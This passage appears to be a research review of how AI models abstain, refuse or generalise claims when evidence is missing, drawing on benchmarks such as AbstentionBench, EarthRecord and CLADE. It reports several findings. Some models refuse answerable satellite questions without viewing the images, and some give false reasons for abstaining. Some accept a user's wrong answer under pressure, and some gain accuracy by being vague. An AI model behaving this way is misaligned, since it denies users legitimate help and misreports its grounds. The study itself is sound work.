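Jülich takes the link between assertion and proof from the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who held that a mathematical statement becomes true only when someone proves it. In classical logic, the digit 7 either appears infinitely often in π or doesn't. Brouwer rejected even that, because nobody has a proof either way. Jülich doesn't adopt Brouwer's theory of truth. In his system, "Undetermined" means that the system isn't entitled to a verdict, and the claim may still be true or false.

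A certificate contains the claim, the evidence or calculation that supports it, the assumptions, the cases it covers, the relevant dates and the origin of the sources. Auditors must be able to check it using a procedure that the system doesn't control. Jülich leaves the standard of evidence and the threshold for asserting a claim to legal, democratic or professional bodies.

His main example is a fictional chatbot that citizens ask whether a minister took bribes for oil leases. The chatbot scores how well the public record supports the accusation, from 0 to 1, and the threshold for asserting it is 0.7. The chatbot must calculate a range guaranteed to contain the score. It asserts the accusation if the whole range is at or above 0.7, denies it if the whole range is below 0.7, and otherwise returns "Undetermined".

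| Public record | Range | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Press reports and anonymous allegations | 0.42–0.81 | Undetermined |
| A committee report based on documents and sworn testimony | 0.76–0.84 | Asserted |
| Alternatively, a report and court proceedings that clear the minister | 0.12–0.29 | Denied |

Given only the press reports, an ordinary chatbot might calculate a single score of 0.73 and reply that the minister was probably corrupt. Jülich's chatbot would reply that it can't assert or deny the accusation, and that no investigation has finished yet. More computing time could narrow the range but not supply the missing evidence.

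The rule for denial is flawed because it treats weak support for a claim as evidence against it. A range of 0.55 to 0.65 would also produce "Denied", although the evidence favours the accusation. Likewise, if the email gave a score between 0.4 and 0.6 to the claim that the tenant's term began on 1 April, the system would deny the claim even though none of her papers contradicts that date. Elsewhere, Jülich describes "Undetermined" as the lack of a certificate for either the claim or its opposite, which suggests that a denial should require evidence for the opposite claim. Scoring that claim separately would achieve this.

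Every "Undetermined" verdict must come with a reason code. The codes are useful because each one points to a different next step.

| Code | Meaning | Example from the lease | What could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-EVIDENCE | The sources don't justify either verdict | No reliable document gives the start date | The signed lease |
| U-SCOPE | The system can't verify a source or confirm that the case is one it covers | Nobody knows who wrote the email | Confirmation from the sender |
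| U-MODEL | The calculated range includes the threshold | The range runs from 0.6 to 0.8 | A more precise calculation |
| U-COMPUTE | The system found no certificate within its computing budget | It stopped before reading every attachment | More computing time |

### Why two possible answers are not enough

Jülich supports the third verdict with a short proof. Suppose a system answers every case in its scope with either "Asserted" or "Denied" and backs each answer with a certificate. Suppose also that any answer whose certificate passes the auditors' check is correct under the declared standard. Anyone could then decide every case in the scope by running the system, checking the certificate and reading the answer.

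If a system can't certify either yes or no in even one case, it can't give a yes-or-no answer in every case and back each one with a valid certificate. A company that sells a tool that always answers yes or no, and claims that evidence supports every answer, is therefore claiming that the tool can decide every case. For a tool that reads leases, one set of papers with no reliable start date would disprove that claim.

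Jülich calls his proof elementary, and its conclusion nearly restates its assumptions. The proof shows that a system needs some third response when it can't certify a verdict, but it doesn't establish how much information that response should contain.

Jülich argues that "Undetermined" is mandatory, whereas developers can adjust an ordinary confidence threshold to trade coverage against risk. But the answer is mandatory only once the scope, standard and computing budget are fixed. An operator could reduce the number of undetermined cases by accepting only leases with a signed start date, or increase it by cutting the budget. Jülich acknowledges that companies could manipulate the rate this way, and wants outsiders to audit the settings and any changes to them.

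### Does "Undetermined" discard useful answers?

Jülich argues for withholding a verdict because fluent answers encourage people to defer to the system and stop examining the evidence. He thinks a reply such as "It is likely that the minister was corrupt" still works as a verdict and has this effect even if the system is well calibrated. He cites experiments in which short conversations with language models shifted voters' preferences more than traditional campaign advertising did. As he describes them, the experiments show that chatbots can persuade people, but not that people reason better when a chatbot withholds its verdict.

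He accepts that his system would often decline to answer and that frustrated users might switch to less careful ones. People whose groups are poorly represented in the data could also receive more undetermined verdicts and so face delays. He asks operators to track the rate of these verdicts for each group and give people a timely way to take their case further. He thinks unwarranted confidence in high-stakes cases often does more harm than declining to answer.

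One objection is that the system discards useful partial answers. If it returns only "Undetermined, U-EVIDENCE", the tenant doesn't even learn the range of possible deadlines.

Jülich's framework allows partial answers. An operator can let the system return a set of options if the lowest possible score of every option in the set is higher than the highest possible score of any option outside it. When the verdict is undetermined, the system can also describe the evidence and link to its sources. The range of deadlines and the conditional answer are separate claims, and the system could certify both from the lease terms and a calendar.

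However, the framework does not require the system to look for such claims. It could return "Undetermined" for the exact date, add a reason code and stop. The objection would be much weaker if the system also had to report the most specific claim it could certify. The tenant would still not receive a hedged answer or a labelled hypothesis, but the system could tell her what is in the email.

Certificates may be hard to produce for large language models. Jülich notes that strict mathematical methods give ranges too wide to settle a verdict, so he suggests adding a checking layer to an ordinary model and using statistical methods instead. Many of these methods guarantee an error rate across a group of cases but give little information about any single claim. Jülich makes this criticism himself, and a certificate based on such methods would not meet the standard he sets. His paper does not test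 a working system.

### OpenAI's published rules

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec a formal framework for model behaviour. The Spec states how OpenAI intends its models to behave, but it isn't evidence of how they actually behave.

In the October 2025 version, OpenAI recommends different precautions for two kinds of mistake. An assistant might pursue the wrong aim because it has misunderstood the user or because a third party has misled it. To prevent this, it should consider which of its actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and ask clarifying questions where appropriate. An assistant might also understand the task but carry it out badly, for example by giving the wrong dose of a medicine. Precautions against this include avoiding factual errors and expressing uncertainty.

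In the lease example, the assistant should ask the tenant whether she wants to leave and tell her that it isn't sure when the term began. This resembles Romanchuk's distinction between contextual and factual evidence, but he would have the assistant answer conditionally when it doesn't know the user's goal. A conditional answer, such as "If you want to leave, give notice now", is enough if the tenant only wants advice. If the assistant can send the notice itself, it needs to ask, because it must know whether she wants to leave before it can decide whether to send the letter.

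These rules have had a low priority. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the rules in an earlier edition of the spec by level of authority. The rules on stating assumptions, asking clarifying questions and expressing uncertainty were guidelines, while the rule against lying was at the higher user level. Guidelines come last in OpenAI's order of authority, so developers' and users' instructions override them.

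According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a later update to the Spec, on 18 August 2026, clarified how assistants should handle "false or unsupported premises" and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The notes don't include details of the change to the guidance on premises.

OpenAI also treats excessive caution as a fault. When it updated its GPT-5.3 Instant model in March 2026, it said the new version produced fewer "unnecessary dead ends" and caveats, and used less overly declarative phrasing. The release notes give no measurements for either change.

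## Refusing for lack of grounds

An assistant that refuses because it can't ground an answer can still tell the user which fact is missing, why the answer depends on it, what the evidence does establish and what would settle the question. In the lease example, a full refusal would add the parts in this table to the bare statement "I can't determine the deadline."

| Part | Wording for the tenant | What it lets her do |
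|---|---|---|
| What is missing | "I can't name the last day for notice, because only an informal email gives a start date." | Look for a document the assistant hasn't seen |
| Why it matters | "The deadline is six months before a five-year term ends, so a later start means a later deadline." | Judge how exact the start date has to be |
| What is known | "The deadline falls between 30 June 2028 and 30 June 2029." | Act by the earliest date if she learns nothing more |
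| What would settle it | "The signed lease should give the date. If you don't have a copy, ask your landlord for one." | Get the answer |

The bare refusal is true, but she can't tell from it whether to search her files, write to her landlord or give up. The full refusal includes a downgraded answer, the range of dates, which needs the same grounding as it would if it were given alone.

A refusal also needs grounds. An assistant that says "The papers don't give a start date" is wrong if the date is in an attachment it never opened. It can avoid this mistake by reporting what it checked, for example "I read the cover sheet, the lease terms and the emails, but I couldn't open the attachment."

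The stated reason for a refusal should be specific enough to suggest a remedy. Besides ambiguity and contradiction, *RefusalBench* has codes for absent information, false premises and information at the wrong level of detail. The last applies if someone asks for a company's average salary and the source gives the salaries of only two of its fifty employees. The code for false premises is too broad to be much help, because it covers both premises that the source contradicts and premises that it merely fails to support, which call for different replies.

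### What tone and added suggestions convey

Two refusals with the same facts can leave a user with different ideas of what went wrong. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) classify refusals using research on how people turn down each other's requests, and apply the scheme to 16 models' replies to 200 harmful prompts. The categories are useful here, but the frequencies may not carry over to refusals for lack of grounds, because these were safety refusals and only 1% of them cited a lack of ability or information.

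The scheme first classifies a reply by what it does rather than what it says it does, so "I can't determine the deadline, but it's 30 September 2028" counts as an answer. It then records the reason given for refusing, because that reason affects where responsibility seems to lie. "I don't have the start date" implies that the tenant could help by finding the date. "I'm not allowed to give legal deadlines" implies that no document would change the reply, and "It would be irresponsible to rely on these papers" suggests that she was wrong to ask. If the only obstacle is the missing date, the first reason is the accurate one.

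The scheme also separates offering an alternative from providing one. An assistant might offer to help the tenant write to her landlord, or include a draft in the same reply. Models offered an alternative in 55% of refusals and provided one in 39%. Some suggestions are judgemental, such as "You should have kept a signed copy", which blames the tenant without helping her find the date.

The share of refusals that included an apology fell from more than 90% in OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 to at most 4% in those from early 2026. This is probably no great loss when the refusal is due to missing evidence, since an apology adds no information. Hedging the refusal can do more harm, because after reading "I'm not sure I can say", the tenant may not know whether the assistant has refused.

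Li and colleagues did not test how users react to these styles, but they cite earlier user studies in which people found brief denials more frustrating and less useful than informative ones. This evidence favours the full refusal.

### Five kinds of expression, not all of them refusals

Wen and colleagues list five types of wording that researchers count as abstention. Only some are refusals in the sense used here.

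| Type in the survey | Example from the lease | Refusal for lack of grounds? |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot assist | "I can't help with that." | Unclear, because a safety refusal could use the same words |
| It refutes the query | "Your landlord didn't waive the notice period." | No, this is a flat correction |
| It gives several perspectives without a preference | "The cover sheet points to one deadline and the lease to another." | No; adding which start date each deadline assumes would make it a conditional answer |
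| It sees a risk and answers cautiously with a disclaimer | "Notice is due by 30 September 2028, but consult a lawyer." | No, it still asserts the date |
| It gives no concrete answer because it lacks knowledge or certainty | "I can't name the deadline without the start date." | Yes |

A high abstention rate can therefore include many replies that answer the question or correct it.

The survey also describes three checks that could lead a system to abstain: whether the question can be answered, how confident the model is in its answer, and whether the question and answer fit human values. Each check gives a score from 0 to 1. The system abstains fully if any score is 0 and answers fully if all three are 1. Between these extremes, its designer chooses how to combine the scores into a single number. The first two checks concern grounding, while the third mostly produces safety refusals. A system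 that keeps only the combined number can't tell the tenant which check failed, so it should also store the reason.

### AbstentionBench and reasoning models

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, June 2025) tested whether models decline to answer when they should. It used 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions to evaluate 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. One question asks how much prednisone to give a dog that was prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight.

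The questions cover six scenarios:

- Nobody knows the answer.
- The question rests on a false premise.
- The answer may have changed since the model's training.
- The answer depends on personal opinion.
- The context lacks a necessary detail.
- The user's intention is unclear.

The main score was recall, the share of these questions on which the model abstained. Another language model judged the replies and matched human labels 88% of the time. The judge counted caveats and partial answers as abstention, so the scores don't measure refusals alone.

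Recall ranged from nearly perfect on a set of questions with famously unknown answers to nearly zero on MediQ, a medical dataset. Model size made almost no difference. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters did about as well on average as the version with 8 billion.

The best-known result concerns reasoning models, which developers train to write out intermediate steps before answering. Kirichenko and colleagues compared DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B, the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning versions were 24% worse at abstaining on average, even on mathematics and science questions. When s1.1 was allowed to reason at greater length, it answered answerable questions more accurately, but it abstained on unanswerable ones about as often in one dataset and less often in another. Varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

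The reasoning often contained doubts that the final answer left out. The researchers suspect that rewarding correct final answers in training pushes models towards giving an answer. Consistent with this, the Tülu 3 models, which were published at each stage of training, abstained less after the stage that used such rewards. Developers can recover some of the missing refusals by adding a system prompt that describes when to abstain. In both ordinary and reasoning models, such a prompt raised recall without a significant loss of precision.

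The 24% figure comes from two pairs of models. The researchers also made some questions unanswerable by deleting the text before the final question. *EARS* (2026), a paper on refusals in multi-agent systems, warns that artificially altered questions may not resemble what users ask.

### Do newer models still have the problem?

The gap persists in small and medium-sized open models. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) tested reasoning models from six families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The test used 500 questions from AbstentionBench and 500 from QuestBench, which removes a necessary value from school mathematics problems. Although the prompt warned that information might be missing, every reasoning model was worse at abstaining than at answering. The non-reasoning versions were better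 at abstaining overall, but that result came from only four of the six pairs.

This comparison measures the gap between abstaining and answering, so better answers from the reasoning models could explain part of the difference. The reasoning itself is more telling, because the models needed at most about a quarter of it to identify the missing information and then kept reasoning. People in a companion experiment spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones.

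*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) found that raising the reasoning level of GPT 5.4, a larger commercial model, also lowered its abstention rate. The study tested six models on 6,069 pairs of images and instructions for a robot. They abstained in 41.3% of cases where the object named in the instruction was missing, but in only 2.6% where the instruction could refer to more than one object. An earlier study of questions about a robot's surroundings, *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025), found that models with 8 to 32 billion parameters abstained less when prompted to reason, while smaller ones abstained slightly more.

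None of these studies repeats all of AbstentionBench on the strongest models of 2026. The closest evidence on those models comes from satellite data, and some of the models have the opposite fault. *EarthRecord* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve models up to four decades of raw satellite records and asked how the land had changed. Every question allowed the answer "insufficient evidence", which was correct for 12 questions because the record had too few clear observations. Another 73 questions, each with a reference answer, asked what was on the ground or what had happened there. The models tried every question three times.

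| Model | Declined when the evidence was insufficient, out of 36 runs | Declined questions about what was on the ground |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 35 | 4.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 35 | 4.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 36 | 29.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36 | 38.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 36 | 42.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5 | 0.0% |

GPT-6 Astra would rank first on a test with only unanswerable questions, but such a test would not reveal its needless refusals. Opus 5.5 declined unanswerable questions almost as reliably and rarely declined answerable ones. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tests both kinds of question by asking each multiple-choice question twice, once with the right answer among the options and once with a wrong one in its place. This makes it possible to distinguish needless refusals from cases where a model picks a wrong option instead of declining.

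### Refusing without looking

Most of the needless refusals in Zhang and colleagues' test came on questions that required the model to map a change from the images. GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra declined to answer 41 such questions in 46% to 67% of runs. When they declined, they had typically made only two or three tool calls and usually hadn't viewed any images.

When these models did answer, they were right 85% to 98% of the time, but they may have chosen the easier questions. Stronger evidence comes from Opus 5.5, which was right every time on nearly half of the questions that Astra declined in all three runs. The same images can be enough for one model and not another, but a model that hasn't looked at them has no basis for calling them insufficient. An assistant would make the same mistake if it told the tenant that her papers lack a start date after reading only the cover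 sheet.

Training can produce a similar shortcut. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* examined models trained on examples of when to decline. The models gave the same answer to a question when the scene changed, and simple classifiers given only the text performed as well as they did. Words such as "who" and "design" disproportionately influenced whether the models declined.

### What happens when "Unknown" is an option

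*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models decline to answer merely because they are offered the option. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite answered 1,000 logic problems, each with premises and a conclusion that was either true or false. The models first chose between "True" and "False", then answered again with "Unknown" as a third option.

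With "Unknown" as an extra option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time, and accuracy over all questions fell from 79.4% to 59.5%. The researchers call this abstention inflation. When they removed "Unknown" again, the models correctly answered about 66% of the questions they had declined, compared with 50% for guessing. In a separate run, the researchers asked the models whether they had declined because of their own limits or because the question had no answer. The models gave the second reason in 94.6% to 100% of cases.

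That explanation was false, since every conclusion either followed from the premises or contradicted them. A user who believed it would stop looking for an answer that could be worked out from the premises. The models could still recognise when premises didn't settle the answer, and chose "Unknown" for 85.1% of a separate set of problems where it was correct.

The 66% figure is weaker evidence that the models should have answered. Ling and colleagues assume that the models knew a share α of the answers and guessed the rest, getting half of those right. Then α + (1 − α)/2 = 0.66, which makes α about 32%. They call this a lower bound, but it depends on the assumption. A model with a 66% chance of being right on every question would get the same score without knowing any answer for certain. If its confidence threshold for answering were 80%, it would be right to decline them all.

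The refusals made the remaining answers more reliable because the models declined many of the questions they were more likely to get wrong. Without the "Unknown" option, the models answered every question and got about 21% wrong. With it, they answered about 65% of the questions and got 59.5% of all questions right, so only about 9% of their answers were wrong. GPT-5.4-nano declined 69.4% of the problems in the harder dataset, which the researchers present as their clearest evidence that the refusals don't reflect genuine uncertainty. But when they removed the option, the model got only 52.5% of those problems right, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

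Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word, such as "Triangular" or "Cerulean", changed the refusal rate by at most 6.2 percentage points. One model's response described its use of "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". The researchers conclude that the extra option itself triggers the refusals. The results are equally consistent with the models being uncertain and using whichever option let them avoid committing to an answer.

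The effect was also limited to certain formats and models. Adding "Unknown" to ordinary four-option questions about science, medicine and other subjects reduced accuracy by only 1.2 points. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, increased these refusals in the smaller models of Google's Gemma family but had little effect in those with 26 and 31 billion parameters. Developers who add an "insufficient evidence" option should therefore test it on answerable questions in the same format, with the model they plan to use.

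### Refusal under pressure

A claim earlier in the conversation can also change whether a model refuses, even when the evidence stays the same. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly, 2026) tested this with four open-weight models. Each model first answered difficult questions without documents. The researchers then showed it one of its wrong answers again, with a fixed set of passages. In one version, the answer appeared as the assistant's own confident statement, "The answer is c." In another, the user said, "I'm certain the answer is c. Please confirm it."

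Some passages were on the right topic but did not contain the answer, so refusing was usually reasonable. With these passages, the confident statement lowered the refusal rate by 31.9 percentage points for Gemma and 6.7 for gpt-oss, compared with no earlier claim. The insistent user raised it by 41.3 points for gpt-oss and 21.1 for Qwen3.5, and hardly changed it for Gemma. Nemotron almost never refused in any version.

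When Gemma refused less often, it gave wrong answers to many of the questions it would otherwise have declined. It declined 383 of the questions when no earlier claim was present. After the confident statement, it repeated the wrong answer on 160 of those and gave a different wrong answer on 31. Similarly, an assistant that has told the tenant "The deadline is 30 September 2028" may repeat that date later, even though it would have refused to name one if she had asked in a new conversation.

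The rise in refusals under insistence is harder to interpret because, as Pagadala and colleagues point out, the insistent version changes the speaker, the wording and the request at once. A model that replies "I can't confirm that" may be responding to the request for confirmation rather than to pressure, and their scoring can count this reply as a refusal. The reply is also sensible when the passages lack the answer and the user is wrong.

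Refusing is a fault when the passages contain the answer, because the model has the evidence to correct the user. In that case, the insistent user lowered gpt-oss's accuracy from 94.9% to 82.4% and raised its refusal rate from 0.4% to 8.3%. Of the 468 questions it had answered correctly when the user had made no earlier claim, it declined to answer 34 and accepted the user's wrong answer on 19.

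## Downgrading a claim

An assistant that can't ground an exact answer can still generalise the claim or hedge it. In the lease example, a hedge gives the tenant an exact date, but she has to judge how much doubt "probably" expresses. If the assistant generalises the claim to a range of dates, she can rely on the range without making that judgement.

### Generalising one claim at a time

A long answer usually mixes facts that the model knows well with details that it is guessing. "Amelia Earhart was an American aviator born on July 24, 1897" gives a nationality, a profession and a date, and a model might be sure of everything except the day. If it refused to answer or deleted the sentence, the reader would lose all of this. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, propose a method called atom-wise Selective Abstraction, which makes only the doubtful claims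 less specific. An "atom" is a single claim. The method has six steps:

1. The model writes its answer as usual and splits it into short claims that each state one fact.
2. It gives every claim a confidence score from 0 to 100.
3. For each claim below the confidence threshold, it writes a series of less specific versions, such as "July 1897", "1897" and "the 1890s". Each version must be true if the one before it is true.
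4. It scores these versions, taking the original claim's score into account.
5. It keeps the most specific version that scores above the threshold, and drops the claim if none does.
6. It combines the chosen versions into a coherent text.

If the threshold is 85 and the model scores the full date at 60, the month at 70 and the year at 90, the final text will give only the year of Earhart's birth, 1897. Scores should rise as the versions become less specific, because a claim can't be more probable than one that follows from it. Goren and colleagues checked 582 steps between versions by hand and found that in 96.2% of them, the later version was less specific than the earlier one and followed from it.

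A simpler approach is to tell the model how sure it must be before it includes a claim. Goren and colleagues tried this on two models with thresholds of 10%, 50% and 90%, and changing the threshold had no consistent effect on risk or coverage. Developers who want to control the level of detail therefore seem to need the separate steps.

### Measuring the information that survives

To compare generalising with deleting, the researchers needed to measure how much information each leaves in the text. Their measure treats a claim as a filter. "Born in London" rules out everyone born elsewhere, and the fewer people a claim fits, the more informative it is. For a claim *c*, the formula is:

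I(*c*) = 1 − log(size of the matching set) / log(size of the full set)

The full set contains everything of the same kind as the subject, such as all people. The matching set contains the members of the full set that fit the claim. Goren and colleagues take the sizes of both sets from Wikidata, a public database of facts.

| Claim about a person | People in Wikidata who fit | I(*c*) |
|---|---|---|
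| Is a person | 12,352,844 | 0 |
| Was born in England | 135,340 | 0.28 |
| Was born in London | 20,313 | 0.39 |

If a model replaces "born in London" with "born in England", about 70% of the information is kept (0.276/0.393). The broader claim matches nearly seven times as many people, but the loss is modest because the formula uses logarithms. A text's coverage is the total information in its claims after the change divided by the total before it.

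Wikidata includes only some of the people who have ever lived, so its counts are rough. When a human annotator estimated the sizes of the sets for 100 claims, half the scores were within 0.05 of those from Wikidata, and the average difference was 0.113. The annotator's scores and Wikidata's had a correlation of 0.80. The measure is therefore better for comparing methods across many claims than for judging any single claim.

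The score also doesn't measure how useful a claim is to a particular reader. Suppose the tenant's deadline could fall on any of the 1,826 days in a five-year period. An exact date scores 1, while the range from 30 June 2028 to 30 June 2029 covers 366 days and scores 0.21. But if she plans to give notice early, the range gives her nearly all the information she needs.

### Is generalising better than deleting?

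Goren and colleagues tested five models on two sets of questions. FactScore asks for biographies of 183 people, and the 76 questions taken from LongFact cover a wide range of subjects. A separate program searched Wikipedia for support for each claim and counted the claim as wrong if it found none.

Raising the threshold lowers both risk and coverage, so varying it traces a curve of risk against coverage. A smaller area under the curve means less risk for the same amount of information. The table gives this area, multiplied by 100, for FactScore, and the results of a separate test in which GPT-5.6 Sol compared generalised answers with the originals, using 20 pairs for each model. GPT-5.6 Sol judged each pair three times on both accuracy and useful detail, and the majority verdict counted.

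| Model | Area when deleting doubtful claims | Area when generalising them | Generalised answer preferred / tie / original preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11.64 | 7.49 | 3 / 5 / 12 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.43 | 44.56 | 18 / 2 / 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 70.96 | 59.03 | 15 / 4 / 1 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 46.99 | 40.31 | 12 / 3 / 5 |
| Qwen3-4B Thinking | 45.90 | 41.09 | 10 / 7 / 3 |

Generalising doubtful claims worked better than deleting them for every model. The area was 36% smaller for GPT-5.2 and 21% smaller on average, and the average improvement on LongFact was 13%. The average advantage over letting the model rewrite each doubtful claim freely, without producing a series of versions, was smaller, at 7% to 8%.

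In the preference test, the judge preferred the generalised answer in 58 of 100 pairs across all models and the original in 21, but for GPT-5.2 it preferred the original four times as often as the generalised answer. GPT-5.2's two answers were often about equally accurate, and the original had more detail. When a model makes few errors, generalising helps less and removes more correct detail. Twenty pairs per model is a small sample, although a human who judged 30 of the pairs agreed with the majority on 25.

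The risk scores may also slightly favour generalising. The program counts a specific claim as wrong if it is true but missing from Wikipedia. If Wikipedia supports a vaguer version, generalising the claim appears to remove an error when it only removes a detail.

### Setting the threshold

A threshold of 80 doesn't mean 80% of the remaining claims will be right. In a small test on ten biographies, gpt-oss-120b used a threshold of 80 and retained 75.8% of the information, but Wikipedia still didn't support 64% of its claims because the model had been far too confident. Developers therefore need to set the threshold using answers whose accuracy they have checked.

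Goren and colleagues describe a procedure for choosing the threshold. For each claim in a set of checked answers, they find the lowest threshold at which the method would choose a correct version, which is zero if the original claim is correct. They then sort these values and pick the one at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where *n* is the number of claims and α is the target risk. With 99 claims and a target of 10%, they would pick the 90th value. About one new claim in ten should then need a higher threshold and come out wrong.

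When the researchers tried this with 30% of the questions as the checked set, the measured risk was close to the target on average. The guarantee depends on new claims resembling the checked ones. Thresholds set on LongFact worked less well on FactScore, though a lower target still gave a lower risk. Developers also have to choose the target, based on how much errors and missing details would harm their users.

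The measured risk also depends on whether dropped claims are counted. If a dropped claim counts as a success, the target applies to all the original claims rather than to those the user reads. For example, if the method starts with 100 claims, drops 50 and leaves 10 errors, the risk is 10% of the original claims but 20% of the claims the user reads.

### Problems with generalising claims separately

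A text can mislead even if each claim in it is acceptable. In one of Goren and colleagues' examples, the original answer said that the Ice Bucket Challenge, a charity campaign, raised $115 million in eight weeks and an additional $2.8 million during the 2010s. With the threshold at 90, only the smaller figure remained, so a reader would conclude that the campaign had raised $2.8 million in total.

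High thresholds can also produce claims that are too vague to be worth making. At a threshold of 95, the same text included the claim that Beyoncé "joined an online activity". In another example, a user asked why a friend hadn't replied after an argument, and at 90 the model suggested that the friend "might be experiencing something".

The usual series of increasingly vague answers may also skip the most useful one. For the tenant's deadline, a model would probably move from "30 September 2028" to "September 2028", then "2028", then "the 2020s". Her papers don't support "2028", because the deadline could fall in 2029, and "the 2020s" is safe but too vague to be useful. The best answer is the one-year range, which the assistant can find only by working through the lease terms.

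The method can't correct errors the model is confident about, because it leaves high-scoring claims unchanged. It also increased the average response time in the test on ten biographies, from 109 to 281 seconds for gpt-oss-120b and from 8.5 to 80 seconds for gpt-oss-20b.

### Generalising from repeated answers

A model can also estimate its uncertainty by answering the same question many times. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) uses the spread of these answers to decide how vague the final claim should be.

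Suppose a model answers "When did Brexit happen?" 100 times and gives 2020 in 50 answers, 2016 in 30 and 2019 in 20. The system starts with the most common answer and adds the others in order of similarity, so it adds 2019 before 2016 even though 2016 is more common. This produces a series of sets, each containing the one before.

| Set of answers | Share of the 100 answers | A claim that covers the set |
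|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 50% | Brexit happened in 2020 |
| 2020, 2019 | 70% | Brexit happened in 2019 or 2020 |
| 2020, 2019, 2016 | 100% | Brexit happened between 2016 and 2020 |

For each set, a language model writes a claim that fits the answers in the set and excludes those outside it. The researchers had to present the sets as the beliefs of someone who might be wrong, because otherwise the model often ignored answers it considered false.

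The system then needs a rule for what share of the sampled answers a claim must cover. Jiang and colleagues try different shares on calibration questions with known answers and use a statistical test to find those that reliably meet a target accuracy. If a share of 60% meets the target, the system would answer "2019 or 2020" in this example. On two sets of factual questions, accuracy on new questions stayed within the range the calibration predicted.

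The guarantee covers the average over many questions, so it doesn't show that any single claim has good evidence. Repeated answers can also agree for a bad reason. If an assistant reads the tenant's papers 100 times and always trusts the informal email, it will answer "30 September 2028" every time, and the system would have no reason to make the date less specific.

### Buying accuracy with vagueness

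A vague claim is harder to get wrong, so a system can raise its accuracy just by being less specific. Under the grading instructions in Jiang and colleagues' paper, for example, the grader must accept "Living thing" and even "Something" when the correct answer is "Lion", and "Somebody wrote it" when the question is about who wrote *The Great Gatsby*.

Jiang and colleagues wanted a grader that wouldn't penalise a model for generalising, which is reasonable when the aim is to test whether its claims are true. But a system could get a perfect score from this grader by answering "something" every time. They report that their method makes a small model more accurate than GPT-4o on a set of difficult questions, but the small model could gain points by being less specific, so the comparison doesn't show that it knew more.

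When the researchers simply asked a model to make its claims less specific, it often replaced names with "someone" or "something". Training it on examples from their system helped, but not always. One trained model was given the claim "Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994". When it had to be "somewhat confident", it wrote that he was born in 1994. When it had to be "confident", it wrote that he was born on a day that isn't "a typical or common birthdate". The second version is vague, but it isn't a valid generalisation because it doesn't follow from the original date.

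Tests of generalising should therefore measure how much information remains as well as accuracy. Goren and colleagues measure the remaining information as coverage. An answer of "something" would be perfectly accurate but have almost no coverage.

### When the source gives only a category

Sometimes the source is less specific than the question. A user might ask which disease the drug lovastatin treats, but the retrieved page mentions only hyperlipidemia, a family of conditions. If the user needs the exact condition, a good answer would be "The page lists hyperlipidemia, but doesn't specify which type."

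In *CLADE*, Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) tested what models do with such pages. They asked 856 multiple-choice questions about drugs and diseases, each offering five specific diseases and the option "Not enough information to tell". Some pages named the exact disease, some named only its category and some mentioned neither. The main results cover three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and the 481 questions whose wrong options were all closely related diseases.

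A page that mentioned neither the exact disease nor its category raised refusals by 28.5 percentage points compared with no page. A page that mentioned only the category raised them by 14.7 points, so the models answered 13.8 points more often than with the page that mentioned neither. About half of those extra answers were wrong. Of the answers that the models gave, 84% to 95% were correct when the page named the exact disease, compared with 45% to 59% when it named only the category.

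The questions with category pages might have differed in other ways, so the researchers also edited the pages for 130 questions. In one version they replaced the exact disease with its category, and in the other they deleted every sentence that mentioned the disease. The models refused 17.4 percentage points less often with the category than with the sentences deleted. One of the three, Qwen2.5-7B, had shown almost no gap in the first comparison, but here it refused 43.8% of the time with the category and 70.0% with the sentences deleted.

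A category makes a question look answerable because it rules out most other answers. For the antibiotic moxifloxacin, the page mentioned only pneumonia, yet all five models tested chose a specific bacterial type, one of them with a confidence of 1.00. Some picked Legionnaires' disease, which was counted as wrong based on the database. Rayeed and colleagues note that the drug does treat it, so the measured error rate is somewhat too high.

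None of the multiple-choice options let a model answer with just the category. In a smaller test without options, the models saw 40 category pages and never named the exact disease. Between 17.5% and 45% of their answers gave the category instead. Rayeed and colleagues count these answers as failures because the prompt asked for one specific disease or a refusal.

These answers are more useful than that scoring suggests, since the page does support the category. But the models didn't mention that the page leaves the subtype open, so a user who asks for a specific disease and reads "acute myeloid leukemia" will assume that this is the full answer. A downgraded answer should make clear which detail is missing.

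Telling the models to refuse when a page gave only a broad category raised refusals by 15.2 points on those pages, but also by 9.1 points on pages that named the exact disease. The models refused more often in general without getting much better at distinguishing the two kinds of page.

The category can also help a system find the exact answer. Given the right category, a medical database listed a median of 14 diseases, and the list included the correct one 98.5% of the time. Finding the right category was harder, because a page about a drug often mentions several other conditions. When Qwen2.5-7B chose the category from the page, the list included the answer for only 30% of the questions.

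### Do hedges match a model's confidence?

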